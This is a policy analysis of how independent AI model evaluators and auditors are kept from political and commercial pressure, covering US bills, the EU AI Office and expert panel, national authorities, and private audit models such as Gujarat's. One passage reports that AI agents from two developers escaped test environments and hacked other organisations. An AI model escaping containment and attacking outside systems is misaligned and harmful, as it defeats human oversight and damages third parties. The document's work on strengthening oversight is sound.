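| FRONTIER Act (Representative Lori Trahan) | The government could block a model, but there would be no binding federal safety standards | With few fixed standards, a good deal would depend on judgement, and political pressure on that judgement would be hard to detect |
| MONITOR Act (Senator Adam Schiff) | Advanced models would need approval before release | Each test could decide whether a company may sell its product, so the White House and the company would both have strong reasons to press the testers |
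| SAFE AI Act (a discussion draft) | Government evaluators would work inside AI companies, and the government could require limits on how fast capabilities grow | The evaluators would probably have civil service protection, for what it is now worth, but might grow close to the company around them |

Adding a clause to protect the head's tenure could even make things worse. In earlier cases the Supreme Court usually struck out an unlawful limit on removal and left the agency's powers in force. Congress might therefore give a regulator strong powers because it trusted the head's independence, only for the President to gain control of those powers. In his concurring opinion in *Slaughter*, Justice Neil Gorsuch doubted that Congress would have given independent agencies so much authority had it foreseen this. A bill can address the problem by providing that certain powers lapse if a court strikes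 down the removal protection attached to them.

It would be safer to separate the testers from the official who can block a model. The regulator's head would serve at the President's pleasure. The testing director would have no power over developers and would serve a fixed term, with *Perkins* as the legal basis. The President could still overrule a worrying test result and allow the release, but he would have to do so openly, through an official who answers to him, and without changing the result.

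Congress can also protect the reports without protecting anyone's job. The Congressional Research Service notes that the Supreme Court has never questioned general procedural rules for agencies, and it mentions quorums and supermajority votes among the options still open to Congress. A quorum would be a poor choice for an AI evaluator, because a President could block an unwelcome report by dismissing enough members to leave the body unable to act. Instead, each report should go to Congress and the public 30 days after the tests end unless a supermajority of a bipartisan board votes to withhold specific passages. A President could still dismiss a director who published on time, but any successor or acting director would have the same deadline.

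## The European Union's AI Office, expert panel and national authorities

The AI Office has legal powers that AISI and CAISI lack. It can demand access to a general-purpose model, and since 2 August 2026 the European Commission has been able to fine a developer that refuses. But the AI Office is part of the Commission, which also promotes the European AI industry.

### A regulator that also promotes AI

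*Commission Decision of 24 January 2024 establishing the European Artificial Intelligence Office* placed the Office inside DG CONNECT, the European Commission's department for digital policy. The Office follows that department's annual management plan and the Commission's internal procedures. A footnote specifies that the Office is not a "European Office" under the EU's financial rules, unlike OLAF, the EU's anti-fraud office.

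The decision gives the Office two jobs that can conflict. The Office develops tests for general-purpose models, investigates suspected breaches of the AI Act and helps to prepare the Commission's decisions on these cases. It must also support the "accelerated development, roll-out and use" of trustworthy AI and contribute to the EU's competitiveness. In November 2026 the Commission was advertising the AI Office's call for European AI providers to present their products to the EU's network of innovation hubs.

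An American developer could therefore object that the office testing its model also promotes its European competitors. Under the objective test, the developer would not have to show that this had affected the evaluation. It would have a fair argument if the same officials did both jobs, but a weaker one if separate teams did them.

The promotion work and the tests also share a funding source. The Office's officials come from DG CONNECT's existing staff, and its operating costs come from the AI part of the Digital Europe Programme, an EU fund for spreading digital technology. Digital Watch's *European Commission to establish European AI Office for EU AI Act enforcement* reported that an earlier draft of the decision gave the Office a separate budget line and that officials were still discussing how much autonomy it should have. The final decision contains no separate budget line.

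The AI Act gave the AI Office no additional autonomy. It defines the Office as a "function" of the Commission and treats every reference to the Office as a reference to the Commission, as artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 92* notes. The Office therefore has no legal powers of its own that the rest of the Commission would have to respect.

### Powers to test and to fine

Article 92 of the AI Act allows the AI Office to evaluate a general-purpose model after consulting the AI Board, which represents the member states. The Office may check whether a developer is complying with the Act if the documents it has requested are not enough. It may also investigate systemic risks, which are large-scale dangers from the most capable models. The Commission can demand access to the model and appoint independent experts to test it. The current text is in the European Commission's *Article 92*.

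*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) added details to the Commission's powers less than two weeks before they took effect. The Commission can ask for a model's weights (the numbers set during training) and for any access that the developer's employees have. It can also make the developer switch off logging, so that the company cannot watch the tests and prepare its next model for them. In urgent cases, it can keep a model off the market before opening formal proceedings if the evidence initially suggests a breach. Fines can reach 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

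With these powers, the Office largely avoids AISI's dependence on developers' goodwill for access, but it is less well placed to use that access. In July, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) put the evaluation unit at 36 people. In October, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026) cited a New York Times estimate of about 40 in the AI safety unit. AISI has more than a hundred technical staff. A small team can hire outside experts, but it still has to choose them, brief them and judge their work.

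The July regulation also covers those experts' conflicts of interest. The Commission must consider whether an expert shares owners, managers or staff with a developer, and whether the two have had a contract in at least the past 12 months. It must also consider whether it has appointed the expert before. This is sensible, because an expert who depends on the Commission for repeat work may want to please it.

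The grounds for removing an expert are less satisfactory. Under the regulation, the Commission can end an appointment because of a developer's objection only if the objection "manifestly and unequivocally" proves that the expert does not meet the criteria. It can end one because of a change in the expert's circumstances only if the change creates "serious doubt". Both thresholds look higher than the legitimate doubt standard that the Court of Justice applied in *D & A Pharma*. The Commission would be wise to interpret its regulation in line with that ruling, because a developer might otherwise get an evaluation annulled even if it was sound in every other respect.

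### Whether the Commission's independence protects the Office

Article 17(3) of the Treaty on European Union requires the Commission to be "completely independent", and its members may not seek or take instructions from any government or other institution. The wording resembles the standard for data protection authorities. One argument is that the AI Office, as part of the Commission, needs no further protection because no national minister can tell the Commission what to do.

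The treaty protects the Commission from outsiders, but the AI Office also needs protection from the Commission. Under the EU's staff rules, officials may not take instructions from anyone outside their institution but are expected to follow their superiors. The AI Office's head works under the director-general of DG CONNECT, who answers to Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner for technology. No published rule prevents Virkkunen from telling the Office to test one model, leave another alone or rewrite a report.

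Germany's defence of its "internal" oversight failed in 2010 because the overseers belonged to a government with its own interests. The Commission also has its own interests, so by that standard the AI Office fails the test of freedom from instructions, although the Commission as a whole would pass it.

The AI Office might still meet the weaker standard of functional separation. The safety unit is a distinct team, and the AI Act gives its work a clear legal purpose. But DG CONNECT provides its staff and money, and nobody outside the Commission appears to check who can change an evaluation. If the safety unit's manager also supervised the call for European AI products, the separation would be very weak.

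The Commission can cite competition law in its defence, since it has investigated and fined companies for decades while also running the EU's economic policies. In *Schindler Holding v Commission* (2013), a case about a lift manufacturers' cartel, the Court of Justice accepted that the Commission could impose fines without being a court, because the EU's courts could fully review its decisions. The AI Act likewise lets the Court cancel, reduce or increase a fine.

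This is a good answer to a developer that has been fined, but it does not help the public if the Commission fails to act when it should. There may then be no decision for a developer to challenge, and an outsider will rarely have the right to bring a case or the evidence to win one.

In October 2026, the Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic for information after AI agents from both companies had escaped from test environments and hacked other organisations. On 4 December, Bloomberg reported that formal proceedings against the companies could open that month or slip to January (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*). A spokesperson confirmed only that the Commission had sent the requests and was assessing the replies.

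Under the July regulation, the Commission, not the testers, decides whether to open proceedings. As Uuk notes, the New York Times reported in September that Commission President Ursula von der Leyen and her commissioners had not yet decided whether to step up regulation, given the economic and geopolitical drawbacks of acting alone. Politicians may reasonably weigh those drawbacks when they choose a penalty, but the drawbacks have no bearing on whether a model escaped or whether its developer had assessed the risk properly.

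Commissioner Virkkunen may also have a reason to be strict. The News International's *Is Europe ready for rogue AI?* (2026) reports that on 9 October she called the EU's existing rules adequate for dealing with rogue agents. Having defended the law in public, she may want a prominent case to prove that it works.

If the Commission opens no investigation, outsiders will struggle to tell why. The technical staff might have found no breach. The lawyers might have advised against a case, since the Act exempts research and, as Constantin (2026) reports in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, lawyers dispute whether it covers these incidents. Or the commissioners might have wanted to avoid a quarrel with Washington. A rule like Eurostat's, giving the AI Office's head sole control over methods and publication, would let outsiders see the technical finding before the commissioners decided whether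 to investigate.

### Sixty experts who can raise an alert

The AI Act's scientific panel is better protected from instructions than the office it advises. Article 68 forbids panel members to seek or take instructions from anyone in carrying out their tasks. The European Commission's *AI Act enforcement gets independent expert support* (2026) announced the appointment of 60 experts on 1 June.

*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/454* governs how the expert panel works. The Commission chooses members after a public call, and it asked candidates for a doctorate or equivalent experience. Each EU state should have one to three nationals on the panel if it has suitable applicants, and at least four fifths of the members must come from the EU, Iceland, Liechtenstein or Norway. The Commission appoints the chair on the members' recommendation, and they nominated Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh.

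Members serve for two years. The Commission may renew their terms, with no stated limit for ordinary members, so an expert who wants to stay has a reason not to annoy it. The grounds for dismissal are fairly narrow and mainly concern conflicts of interest and breaches of confidentiality. But the AI Office may dismiss an expert for breaking the conflict rules, so the body that receives the panel's warnings can remove someone who helps write them. An outside committee would be a better judge of such cases.

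During their term, experts may not work for an AI provider or have a contract with one that could affect their independence. They must publish a declaration of any interest that could reasonably raise doubts about that independence, including relevant interests of close relatives. The regulation sets no waiting period for former employees of providers and no specific rule on shares, although experts who own any would presumably have to declare them.

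These rules allow people with useful experience to serve on the panel, including former employees of AI developers. Miles Brundage, a panel member and co-author of *Frontier AI Auditing*, used to work at OpenAI. The rules are less clear about contracts between a developer and an expert's organisation, because they refer to the expert's own contracts. Another member, Marius Hobbhahn, co-founded Apollo Research, an evaluator that has tested models for OpenAI and Anthropic. Keeping such experts away from work on the developer concerned would usually be enough, because the panel has many other members.

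The panel's most important power is the "qualified alert", a formal warning that a model poses a specific risk at EU level or is capable enough to fall under the stricter rules for systemic risk. It works as follows:

1. Any member may begin preparing an alert without a request from the AI Office.
2. A majority of the panel, at least 31 of the 60 members, must vote for it.
3. The AI Office has two weeks to decide what to do, counted from when it considers the alert complete. It can ask for more information first.
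4. The Office can then start an information request, an evaluation or measures against the model, which may include taking it off the market. Otherwise it closes the alert.

An alert can trigger any of the main powers in the Act, but the Office does not have to use them. The Office also does not have to give reasons for closing an alert, although it must give them when it refuses to request documents from a developer on the panel's behalf. At least a third of the panel's members must support such a request.

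The public may not learn of an alert. The regulation requires the panel's secretariat to publish opinions and recommendations, with exceptions for trade secrets and the EU's "strategic interests", but does not mention alerts by name. The AI Office helps to run that secretariat. Experts are also paid only for tasks that the AI Office requests, so members who investigate a model on their own initiative work unpaid. The Commission could fix both problems by paying members for any alert that wins a majority and publishing a short explanation whenever the Office closes an alert.

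In its first months, the panel has worked closely with the Office. According to the European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*, the panel held a special meeting with Virkkunen on 9 October and then contributed questions to the information requests to OpenAI and Anthropic. The questions covered every case in which a model had escaped containment, any effects in the EU, and what the companies had since changed.

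This probably improved the requests, but it could create a conflict of interest if the same experts later assess how well the Office handled the incidents. The regulation covers one such overlap. If the Commission hires a panel member to evaluate a model, it must remove that person from any panel task they could no longer do impartially.

### National authorities and a weaker word

National authorities supervise many uses of AI, such as software that ranks job applicants, while the AI Office supervises general-purpose models. Under the European Commission's *Article 70*, national authorities must use their powers "independently, impartially and without bias". The GDPR requires "complete independence" and sets detailed rules on tenure, staff and budgets. The only equivalent in Article 70 is a requirement that states provide adequate resources and review them every year.

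The missing adjective matters, but the Court of Justice held in 2010 that independence, even in its ordinary meaning, rules out taking instructions. A developer or a citizen could argue that Article 70 already prevents a minister from dictating the outcome of a case. A government could reply that Article 70 lets states organise their authorities to suit their own needs, and that in the Polish rail case independence meant freedom from interested parties. Most plausibly, an authority may be part of a ministry, but the ministry may not decide individual cases and should not have a stake in them.

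Article 74(8) of the AI Act applies a stricter standard to high-risk systems used in policing, migration and justice, whose supervisor must be a data protection authority or a body with equivalent guarantees. States that give all supervision to an ordinary regulator must therefore protect that part of the regulator's work more strongly than the rest.

Many member states were slow to designate their authorities. *Who Oversees AI in the EU?* found that 13 of the 27 had not announced theirs in July 2025, a week before the deadline. The other 14 relied mostly on existing bodies, and some left out their data protection authority. By March 2026 the European Commission's list of national contact points covered only eight states, according to the European Parliamentary Research Service (2026). In June artificialintelligenceact.eu rated the arrangements as clear in nine states, partly clear in 12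 and unclear in six. Austria, one of the unclear cases, had set up an advice desk but not appointed its authorities. The Commission can take legal action against a state that designates no market surveillance authority.

These figures cover the main authorities. CMS's *There are around 2,000 AI market surveillance authorities in the EU* gives a much larger total, because bodies that already check particular products may also have to check the AI in them. The table shows the main supervisor in each of five states, under either an enacted or a draft law.

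| State | Main supervisor | Position |
|---|---|---|
| Germany | Federal Network Agency | Existing regulator for energy, telecommunications and post |
| Italy | National Cybersecurity Agency | Existing agency under the Prime Minister |
| Spain | Agency for the Supervision of AI | New agency attached to the digital ministry |
| Denmark | Agency for Digital Government | Existing agency under the digital ministry |
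| Luxembourg | National Commission for Data Protection | Data protection authority |

Luxembourg's choice is the safest for independence, because the GDPR already protects the authority. Denmark's agency also helps digitise public services, so it may have to judge AI systems it has encouraged other public bodies to use. Under the reasoning in the Polish case, this conflict of roles is a bigger problem than the agency's place under a minister.

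Italy's data protection authority argued in 2024 that it should supervise AI because it was already independent, but the government preferred agencies closer to the executive. German data protection authorities also offered to supervise AI, but Germany chose the Federal Network Agency, whose independence was at issue in the 2021 energy case. A 2025 draft of the law included an independent chamber within the agency for the sensitive uses covered by Article 74(8). Such a chamber could meet the stricter standard if its members had secure terms and their own staff, but not merely by being called independent.

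The Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments that took effect in 2026, did not change the wording on independence. The only amendment to Article 70 concerns guidance for smaller companies, and the Commission's current text marks no changes to Article 92. The package also postponed important rules on high-risk systems. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that one of them, a duty on some users to assess the effects on fundamental rights, now applies from 2 December 2027. It may therefore be some time before a dispute that tests the new authorities' independence reaches the courts.

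The Commission's original proposal for the Omnibus would also have made the AI Office the sole supervisor of AI systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model. The Future of Life Institute's *Feedback on the Draft Implementing Regulation on AI Office Enforcement Proceedings* comments on separate rules the Commission has since drafted for how the Office conducts proceedings about AI systems. Central supervision makes sense for a system used in all 27 member states. But Article 70 does not cover the Commission, so any work transferred to the AI Office is no longer subject to the Article's independence requirement.

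### The Council of Europe's convention

The Council of Europe's AI convention sets a standard similar to Article 70's. Its Article 26 requires each party to have oversight bodies that work "independently and impartially" and have the powers, expertise and resources they need. It does not require complete independence, fixed terms or a place outside government.

The convention will come into force about three months after five signatories have ratified it, including at least three Council of Europe members. By October 2026 only the EU had ratified it, and the EU does not count towards those three. Once the convention is in force it will bind the EU's institutions, and someone could then cite Article 26 against an oversight role for the AI Office. The argument would be modest, because the EU could designate another body for that role, such as the European Data Protection Supervisor.

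### Meroni and a separate AI agency

A more radical solution would be to move model testing from the Commission to a new EU agency. The main legal obstacle is the Meroni doctrine, which limits the discretion that EU institutions may delegate to other bodies. It comes from *Meroni v High Authority* (1958), in which an Italian steel company challenged a demand to pay a levy on steelmakers that was meant to keep down the price of imported scrap. The High Authority, a forerunner of the Commission, had let two private bodies run the levy scheme.

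The Court of Justice annulled the demand. It held that an institution may delegate clearly defined executive powers if it can supervise their use against objective criteria, but not discretion so wide that it amounts to making economic policy. Such discretion would let the outside body's choices replace those of the institution that the treaty made responsible. The doctrine therefore protects political accountability, which independence can weaken.

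The Court later applied the doctrine more flexibly to public agencies. In *United Kingdom v Parliament and Council* (C-270/12, 2014), Britain challenged a law that let the European Securities and Markets Authority ban short selling (betting that a share price will fall) when financial stability was at risk. The Court upheld the power because the law set detailed conditions for its use and courts could review the agency's decisions. An EU agency can take binding decisions, even in an emergency, if legislation limits its discretion tightly enough.

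Most of an AI evaluator's work would raise few problems under these rulings. An agency that chose its own tests and published the results would make many technical judgements but no binding decisions. A power to demand access to a model would probably also be lawful, since the legislation could specify which models it covered and what the agency had to show. A power to ban any model whose risks seemed to outweigh its benefits would be much more doubtful, because weighing those benefits is close to economic policy. The EU could avoid the problem by copying its system for medicines, in which the agency gives an opinion and the Commission decides.

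The best reason to create an agency is that the EU could give it protections the AI Office lacks, including a director with a fixed term, its own budget and a ban on instructions from the Commission. The EU could leave the promotion of AI to DG CONNECT. If the Commission then decided not to act on a dangerous model, the agency's report would already be public.

The case against an agency is mostly practical. Setting one up can take years. The Commission proposed the EU's new anti-money-laundering authority in 2021, and the authority began work in 2025 and is due to start supervising financial firms directly in 2028. Frontier models will have changed many times over such a period. Splitting a team of about 40 people could also leave both halves too small, and the testers might lose daily contact with the lawyers who use their findings. A separate agency would still be exposed to some political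 influence, because representatives of the member states and the Commission usually sit on its management board.

For now, amending the AI Act looks like the better option. Parliament and the Council could forbid instructions to the AI Office on its methods and findings, give its head a single fixed term and create a separate budget line for it, while leaving decisions on fines and bans with the Commission. The Meroni doctrine would not prevent this, because the powers would stay inside the Commission. The Commission could make some of these changes sooner by revising its 2024 decision on the AI Office, but a later Commission could reverse them just as easily.

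## Keeping private auditors independent of the companies they test

Most of the pressure on a private auditor comes from the developer that hires it. The developer usually chooses the auditor, sets its fee and decides what it may see, and it can hire a different auditor the following year. A ban on ministerial instructions, which the AI Office lacks, would therefore do little to protect a private auditor.

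### How a client can influence its auditor

A developer's first chance to influence an audit comes before it starts, when the developer chooses the auditor. It can interview three firms, hire the one that plans the easiest tests, and never mention the other two. The rejected firms may also learn to propose easier tests at their next interview. Brundage and colleagues want standard terms of engagement to prevent developers from shopping for auditors in this way.

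Payment gives the client a second kind of influence. A fee that depends on a good result is improper, but even a flat fee gives the client influence if the auditor hopes for another contract. A small firm that gets half its income from one developer can hardly afford to lose that client.

An auditor may earn more from selling a company other services than from auditing it. In 2000 the accounting firm Arthur Andersen earned $25 million from auditing the energy company Enron and $27 million from other work for it. Enron collapsed a year later, after hiding billions of dollars of debt. An AI auditor that also helps a developer design safeguards has a similar financial reason to keep the client happy, and may end up testing safeguards it helped design.

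AI developers control access more tightly than most audited companies do, because nobody can test an unreleased model without their help. They rarely need to refuse access to limit an audit, since they can offer three days of testing instead of three weeks, or a version that differs slightly from the one they plan to sell.

Finally, the contract may let the developer edit, delay or block the report. Brundage and colleagues note that outsiders rarely see these contracts and cannot tell whether an auditor softened or withheld a bad finding.

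A rule against one way of influencing auditors may only push developers to use another. If the law bans fees that depend on the audit's result but lets the developer change auditors every year, the developer can still punish an unfavorable report by not renewing the contract.

### What five sets of rules require

The most detailed rules come from the EU's Digital Services Act (DSA), which requires yearly audits of the largest online platforms and search engines. Prighter's *Due Diligence obligations for a transparent and safe online environment* reproduces the article on these audits, Article 37, and the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2024/436* (2024) adds rules on how they work.

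Article 31 of the AI Act covers notified bodies, which are organisations that a member state has approved to check certain high-risk AI systems before sale. It does not apply to general-purpose models, whose developers can follow a voluntary EU code of practice to show that they comply with the Act. The code requires signatories to "ensure that adequately qualified independent external evaluators conduct model evaluations" (quoted in Charnock, Williams and colleagues, *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, 2026).

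In July 2026, Illinois became the first American state to require independent audits of frontier developers, according to *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026). From 2028, the audit rules in the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* apply to companies that train the largest models and have more than $500 million in annual revenue.

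The fifth set, AEF-1, is a voluntary standard from the AI Evaluator Forum. Adan and colleagues describe it as a test of whether a particular evaluation had enough access, computing power, time and freedom of analysis. The table's last column also includes the forum's later conditions for evaluators who work inside companies.

| | DSA | AI Act, notified bodies | EU code of practice | Illinois act | AI Evaluator Forum |
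|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choice | Platform chooses, after checking independence and expertise; ten years in a row at most | Developer usually chooses from the approved bodies | Developer chooses | Developer chooses; auditor needs access to frontier safety expertise | AEF-1 judges the evaluation, whoever chose the evaluator |
| Payment | Platform pays; no result-based fees | No specific rule in Article 31 | No specific rule on fees | Developer pays; no result-based fees | Flat fee allowed for embedded evaluators |
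| Other services | None on related matters for 12 months before and after | No consultancy that could compromise judgement; independence from rivals too | Evaluator must be independent | Neither side may have a financial interest in the other | No other significant business for embedded evaluators |
| Access | All necessary data, systems, staff and premises | Documents and data; the model itself only if other means fail | Free access to the model for outside evaluators | All materials reasonably necessary, under the developer's security rules | At least open-ended queries, ideally the model's internals |
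| Report | Auditor writes it without interference; platform may redact the public version | The body decides whether to issue a certificate | Developer may delay outside evaluators' findings only for a limited time | Developer publishes a summary and a redacted report within 30 days | Evaluator controls the presentation of results |

Under all of these rules, the company still chooses its auditor. The DSA regulation makes the platform responsible for checking that its auditor is independent, so a platform that fails to check breaks the law. But a company that wants a mild audit is a poor judge of whether its auditor is too friendly.

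The DSA is strictest about other services that auditors provide to the platform. Its 12-month ban covers advice on internal controls, staff training and one-off tests commissioned for the platform's own use, but the firm that audits the platform's accounts may also do the DSA audit. Illinois bans a "financial interest in the other party", which most naturally means shares or loans. An auditor that earned ten times its audit fee from consulting for the same company might comply, unless a court interpreted the phrase more broadly.

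The DSA and the Illinois act both let the company influence the standards it is audited against. A DSA auditor chooses its own methods but bases its criteria on the platform's benchmarks. If the platform meets a benchmark the auditor considers too easy, the regulation's preamble calls for a conclusion of "positive with comments". An Illinois auditor checks mainly whether the developer has written, published and followed its own safety framework, so an honest auditor could approve a developer that carefully follows a weak one. The act does not require the auditor to test the model, though readers may assume from the word "audit" that somebody did.

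The two laws also treat redactions differently. Under European Commission guidance, a platform must justify each redaction to the regulators and cannot claim that a whole risk assessment is confidential. In Illinois, the developer must describe and justify what it removes, but the copies it sends to the state are redacted too. The act has a secrecy rule for full reports in the state's possession, so officials may sometimes obtain one, but nobody has to compare the full and redacted versions.

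According to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026), only the state's attorney general can enforce the act, with penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Every company the act covers earns more than 500 times the maximum first penalty in a year. Developers may worry more about the audit reports themselves, which the law firm Cooley warns could become "roadmaps for regulators" or evidence in lawsuits. That risk gives developers another reason to prefer an auditor that writes little down.

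The EU code is less precise about who counts as independent, and it excuses a developer that searched early for a qualified evaluator and found none. AEF-1 gives the evaluator the most control over its methods and report. But Adan and colleagues point out that it assumes the evaluator already has enough access to do an evaluation worth judging.

### The auditors due by 31 December

Six developers have to choose auditors within weeks. The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* names them as Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX. They are parties to the White House Accord of 29 September 2026. Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* describes the accord's commitments as a four-point plan focused on independent audits and internal controls.

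On 3 December, six tech companies agreed to a timetable with the Trump administration's AI task force. *Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31* (Faisal, 2026) reports that each company has until 31 December to set up its own safety-monitoring team and appoint an outside auditor to do the same work. There are no penalties for missing the deadline, and Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026) quotes a description of the accord as "nonbinding".

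*White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) reports that the deadlines for control standards and board reviews come later, in January. The companies will therefore hire their auditors before they settle the standards the auditors are supposed to apply. It is also unclear what rules will govern fees, other services or publication.

In *Schellman CEO*, an opinion piece about a "giant loophole" in the deal, Desai (2026) asks who audits the auditors. Desai runs Schellman, which sells accredited AI assurance and might well gain business from stricter accreditation. But the question is a good one, because a company could meet the December deadline by hiring almost anybody.

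The six companies could fix part of this themselves in the contracts they are about to sign. They could publish the contracts, as the DSA requires platforms to do with their audit agreements, and buy nothing else from the auditor. They could also appoint the auditor for a single three-year term that they could end early only for reasons listed in the contract. This would give the auditor roughly the security of tenure that European courts require for regulators.

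### The Gujarat experiment

The best evidence on what happens when companies choose and pay their own auditors comes from Gujarat, a state in western India that requires its more polluting plants to have a private environmental audit every year. The auditor measures the plant's air and water pollution and reports to the state regulator, which can close a plant that breaks pollution limits. The state already approved the auditors and let them keep the same client for at most three years in a row, compared with ten under the DSA.

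Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, tested a different system with the regulator over two years. Their sample consisted of 473 plants around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat. They put 233 of these in a treatment group at random, while the rest went on hiring their own auditors as before. The treatment changed four things:

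1. The organisers assigned an auditor to each plant at random.
2. A central fund paid the auditors a flat fee, fixed in advance, so plants no longer paid them.
3. Independent engineers made "back-checks", returning to some of the plants soon after the audit to repeat the measurements.
4. In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings were close to those of the engineers.

The researchers also had the engineers repeat measurements at plants under the old system, so they could compare the auditors' reports with the true pollution in both groups. The old system was largely corrupt. Auditors reported that 7 percent of plants exceeded the limit for particulates (the dust and soot in chimney smoke), when 59 percent actually did. A large share of the auditors' readings were just below the limit, where the engineers found relatively few.

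In the treatment group, plants no longer chose or paid their auditors, and the auditors' work might be checked. These auditors were 80 percent less likely to report falsely that a plant met a limit than those under the old system. Some firms audited plants in both groups at the same time, and they too reported more truthfully in the treatment group, so the difference cannot be explained only by dishonest firms being drawn to the old system.

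Pollution in the treatment group also fell by about 0.21 standard deviations compared with the other plants, mostly because the worst polluters cut back. Accurate reports put these plants at the most risk because the regulator reserved its harshest penalties for extreme violations.

The study cannot show how much each of the four changes contributed, because plants in the treatment group received all four at once. Random assignment might have achieved little without back-checks, for example, or back-checks alone might have been enough. Gujarat later made random assignment part of its regular audit system.

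### How far the Gujarat results apply to AI

The DSA and the Illinois act leave in place the same conflict of interest that existed in Gujarat. Auditors there had official approval and a limit on repeat business, but most of their reports on violating plants were still false. AI auditors may be more honest, since many are researchers with reputations to protect and some accept no payment from developers. But nobody has checked their work the way the engineers checked the Gujarat audits, so there is no comparable figure for how often they are wrong.

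Back-checks would be easier in AI in one respect, because a developer can store the exact version of a model that the auditor tested and a second team can repeat the tests months later, whereas a plant's smoke changes from hour to hour. The Frontier Model Forum's *Third-Party Assessments* (2025), a report from an association of developers, finds that repeating tests often reveals coding errors, biased scoring and results that depend on small changes in wording. It also warns that a model's results vary from run to run, so a back-check should compare averages over many runs.

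However, repeating an auditor's tests does not show whether the auditor tried hard enough. Suppose an auditor spends two days trying to get past a model's safeguards, fails, and reports that they held. A second team that repeats the same attempts will get the same result, although a better attacker might have succeeded on the third day. Back-checkers therefore have to be free to invent new attacks. Even then, they may find a flaw because they are more skilled, not because the auditor was careless, which makes it hard to tie an auditor's pay to accuracy. Paying a bonus for every flaw found would encourage auditors to exaggerate.

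The AI market is also much smaller. Six companies have signed the White House Accord, and few organisations can test a frontier model well. A lottery that excludes auditors with a conflict of interest and those without the right specialists may have only one or two left to choose from. With so few models, it would also be harder to tell whether reported scores cluster suspiciously just below a danger threshold than it was with hundreds of plants, where such clustering was easy to see.

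A leaked model could do far more damage than a leaked pollution reading, so a lottery for assigning AI auditors would also need stricter security checks. Honest audits reduced pollution in Gujarat because the regulator could act on them. But under an accord without penalties, a developer might receive an accurate and alarming report and release the model anyway.

These differences affect how an assignment scheme should work, but they don't make it safe to let developers choose their own auditors. A small market probably makes the problem worse, because losing one of six possible clients costs an auditor more than losing one of 473.

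### The developers' case for choosing

Developers argue that they need to select assessors carefully. The Frontier Model Forum says that outside assessors' methods vary in quality, and that few people have both skill in testing models and deep knowledge of a field such as biology. Its members want assessors to prove they can protect confidential information before receiving it, and then to receive only the minimum they need. They also engage assessors "at the times and depths most likely to produce meaningful test signals", which in practice lets the developer decide when and how deeply assessors test.

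Developers have some good reasons to want a say in who audits them. A poor audit could miss a serious danger, and a careless auditor could leak a model's weights. A developer also knows its own systems and can often tell which outside expert would learn the most from a test. If the purpose of the audit is to help the company improve a model before release, the company should be free to choose its auditor, as it would a consultant.

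The forum's own report lists such help, which it calls "supplementation", as one of three uses of outside assessors. In supplementation, experts design tests for the developer's internal use. In the other two, they confirm the developer's evaluations or test its safety claims with different methods. The public relies mainly on these two. A firm that has recently done supplementary work should not then judge the same safeguards. The DSA's 12-month rule would prevent this, because it counts tests for internal purposes as another service.

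For audits that the public is meant to rely on, the concerns about quality and security justify an approved list, but they are much weaker grounds for letting the developer choose an auditor from it. The developer could be allowed to reject an assigned auditor for a specific reason, such as a past leak or work for a rival, and someone else would decide whether the reason was good. It could also be allowed one rejection without giving a reason. With very few auditors available, more than one such rejection would come close to letting the developer choose its auditor.

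### A clearinghouse that assigns auditors

The Federation of American Scientists has proposed a system much like Gujarat's. A federal clearinghouse would accredit private AI auditors, assign them to developers, and collect fees from developers to pay for the audits. Developers would no longer choose their auditors or pay them directly.

Participation would be optional, which is the plan's main weakness. A developer that expected a bad audit could stay out. Members could also threaten to leave together, which would make the clearinghouse depend on its clients much as a single auditor does now. Congress could make membership compulsory. Without a new law, the federal government could still refuse to buy models from developers outside the scheme. Brundage and colleagues recommend writing audit requirements into public procurement, with the strictest requirements for uses such as health and defence.

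The Federation of American Scientists cites *Trump v. Slaughter*, which weakened independent federal agencies, as one reason to have private auditors do the testing. But the clearinghouse would also be federal. If the President can dismiss its head, an official could assign a lenient auditor to a company the White House favours and a harsh one to a company it dislikes. A public lottery among qualified auditors would prevent most of this, because nobody would choose which auditor tests which company. Officials could still influence accreditation, because somebody has to judge which auditors qualify for the lottery.

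A private fund would avoid the President's control and could start sooner. Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* proposes that developers pay into an independently managed fund, partly because competitors who pool their money directly may break competition law. The fund would set minimum criteria for assessors, including experience attacking models and good internal security. The AI Safety Fund, initially run by the non-profit Meridian Institute, is a precedent. With such a fund, developers would not pay their auditors directly, but it would reproduce only half of the Gujarat reform unless it also assigned the auditors.

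### Licences, assurance levels and an overseer

Several American states are pursuing licensing instead. An independent verification organisation (IVO) is an expert body that a government licenses to check whether an AI system meets set criteria. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* reviews the new laws:

- **California** passed a law in September 2026 under which a state agency can recognise organisations as IVOs if they show expertise, independence and documented methods. No developer has to use one. A companion bill requires AI auditors to register with the state by 2029.
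- **Connecticut** is starting a pilot with up to five IVOs.
- **Virginia** has asked a state commission whether they would be feasible and useful.

A federal discussion draft from June 2026 would make the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, since renamed CAISSI) the main licensing body. Under the FRONTIER AI Act, as introduced in July 2026, independent verification organizations (IVOs) licensed through the Commerce Department would assess large developers every six months.

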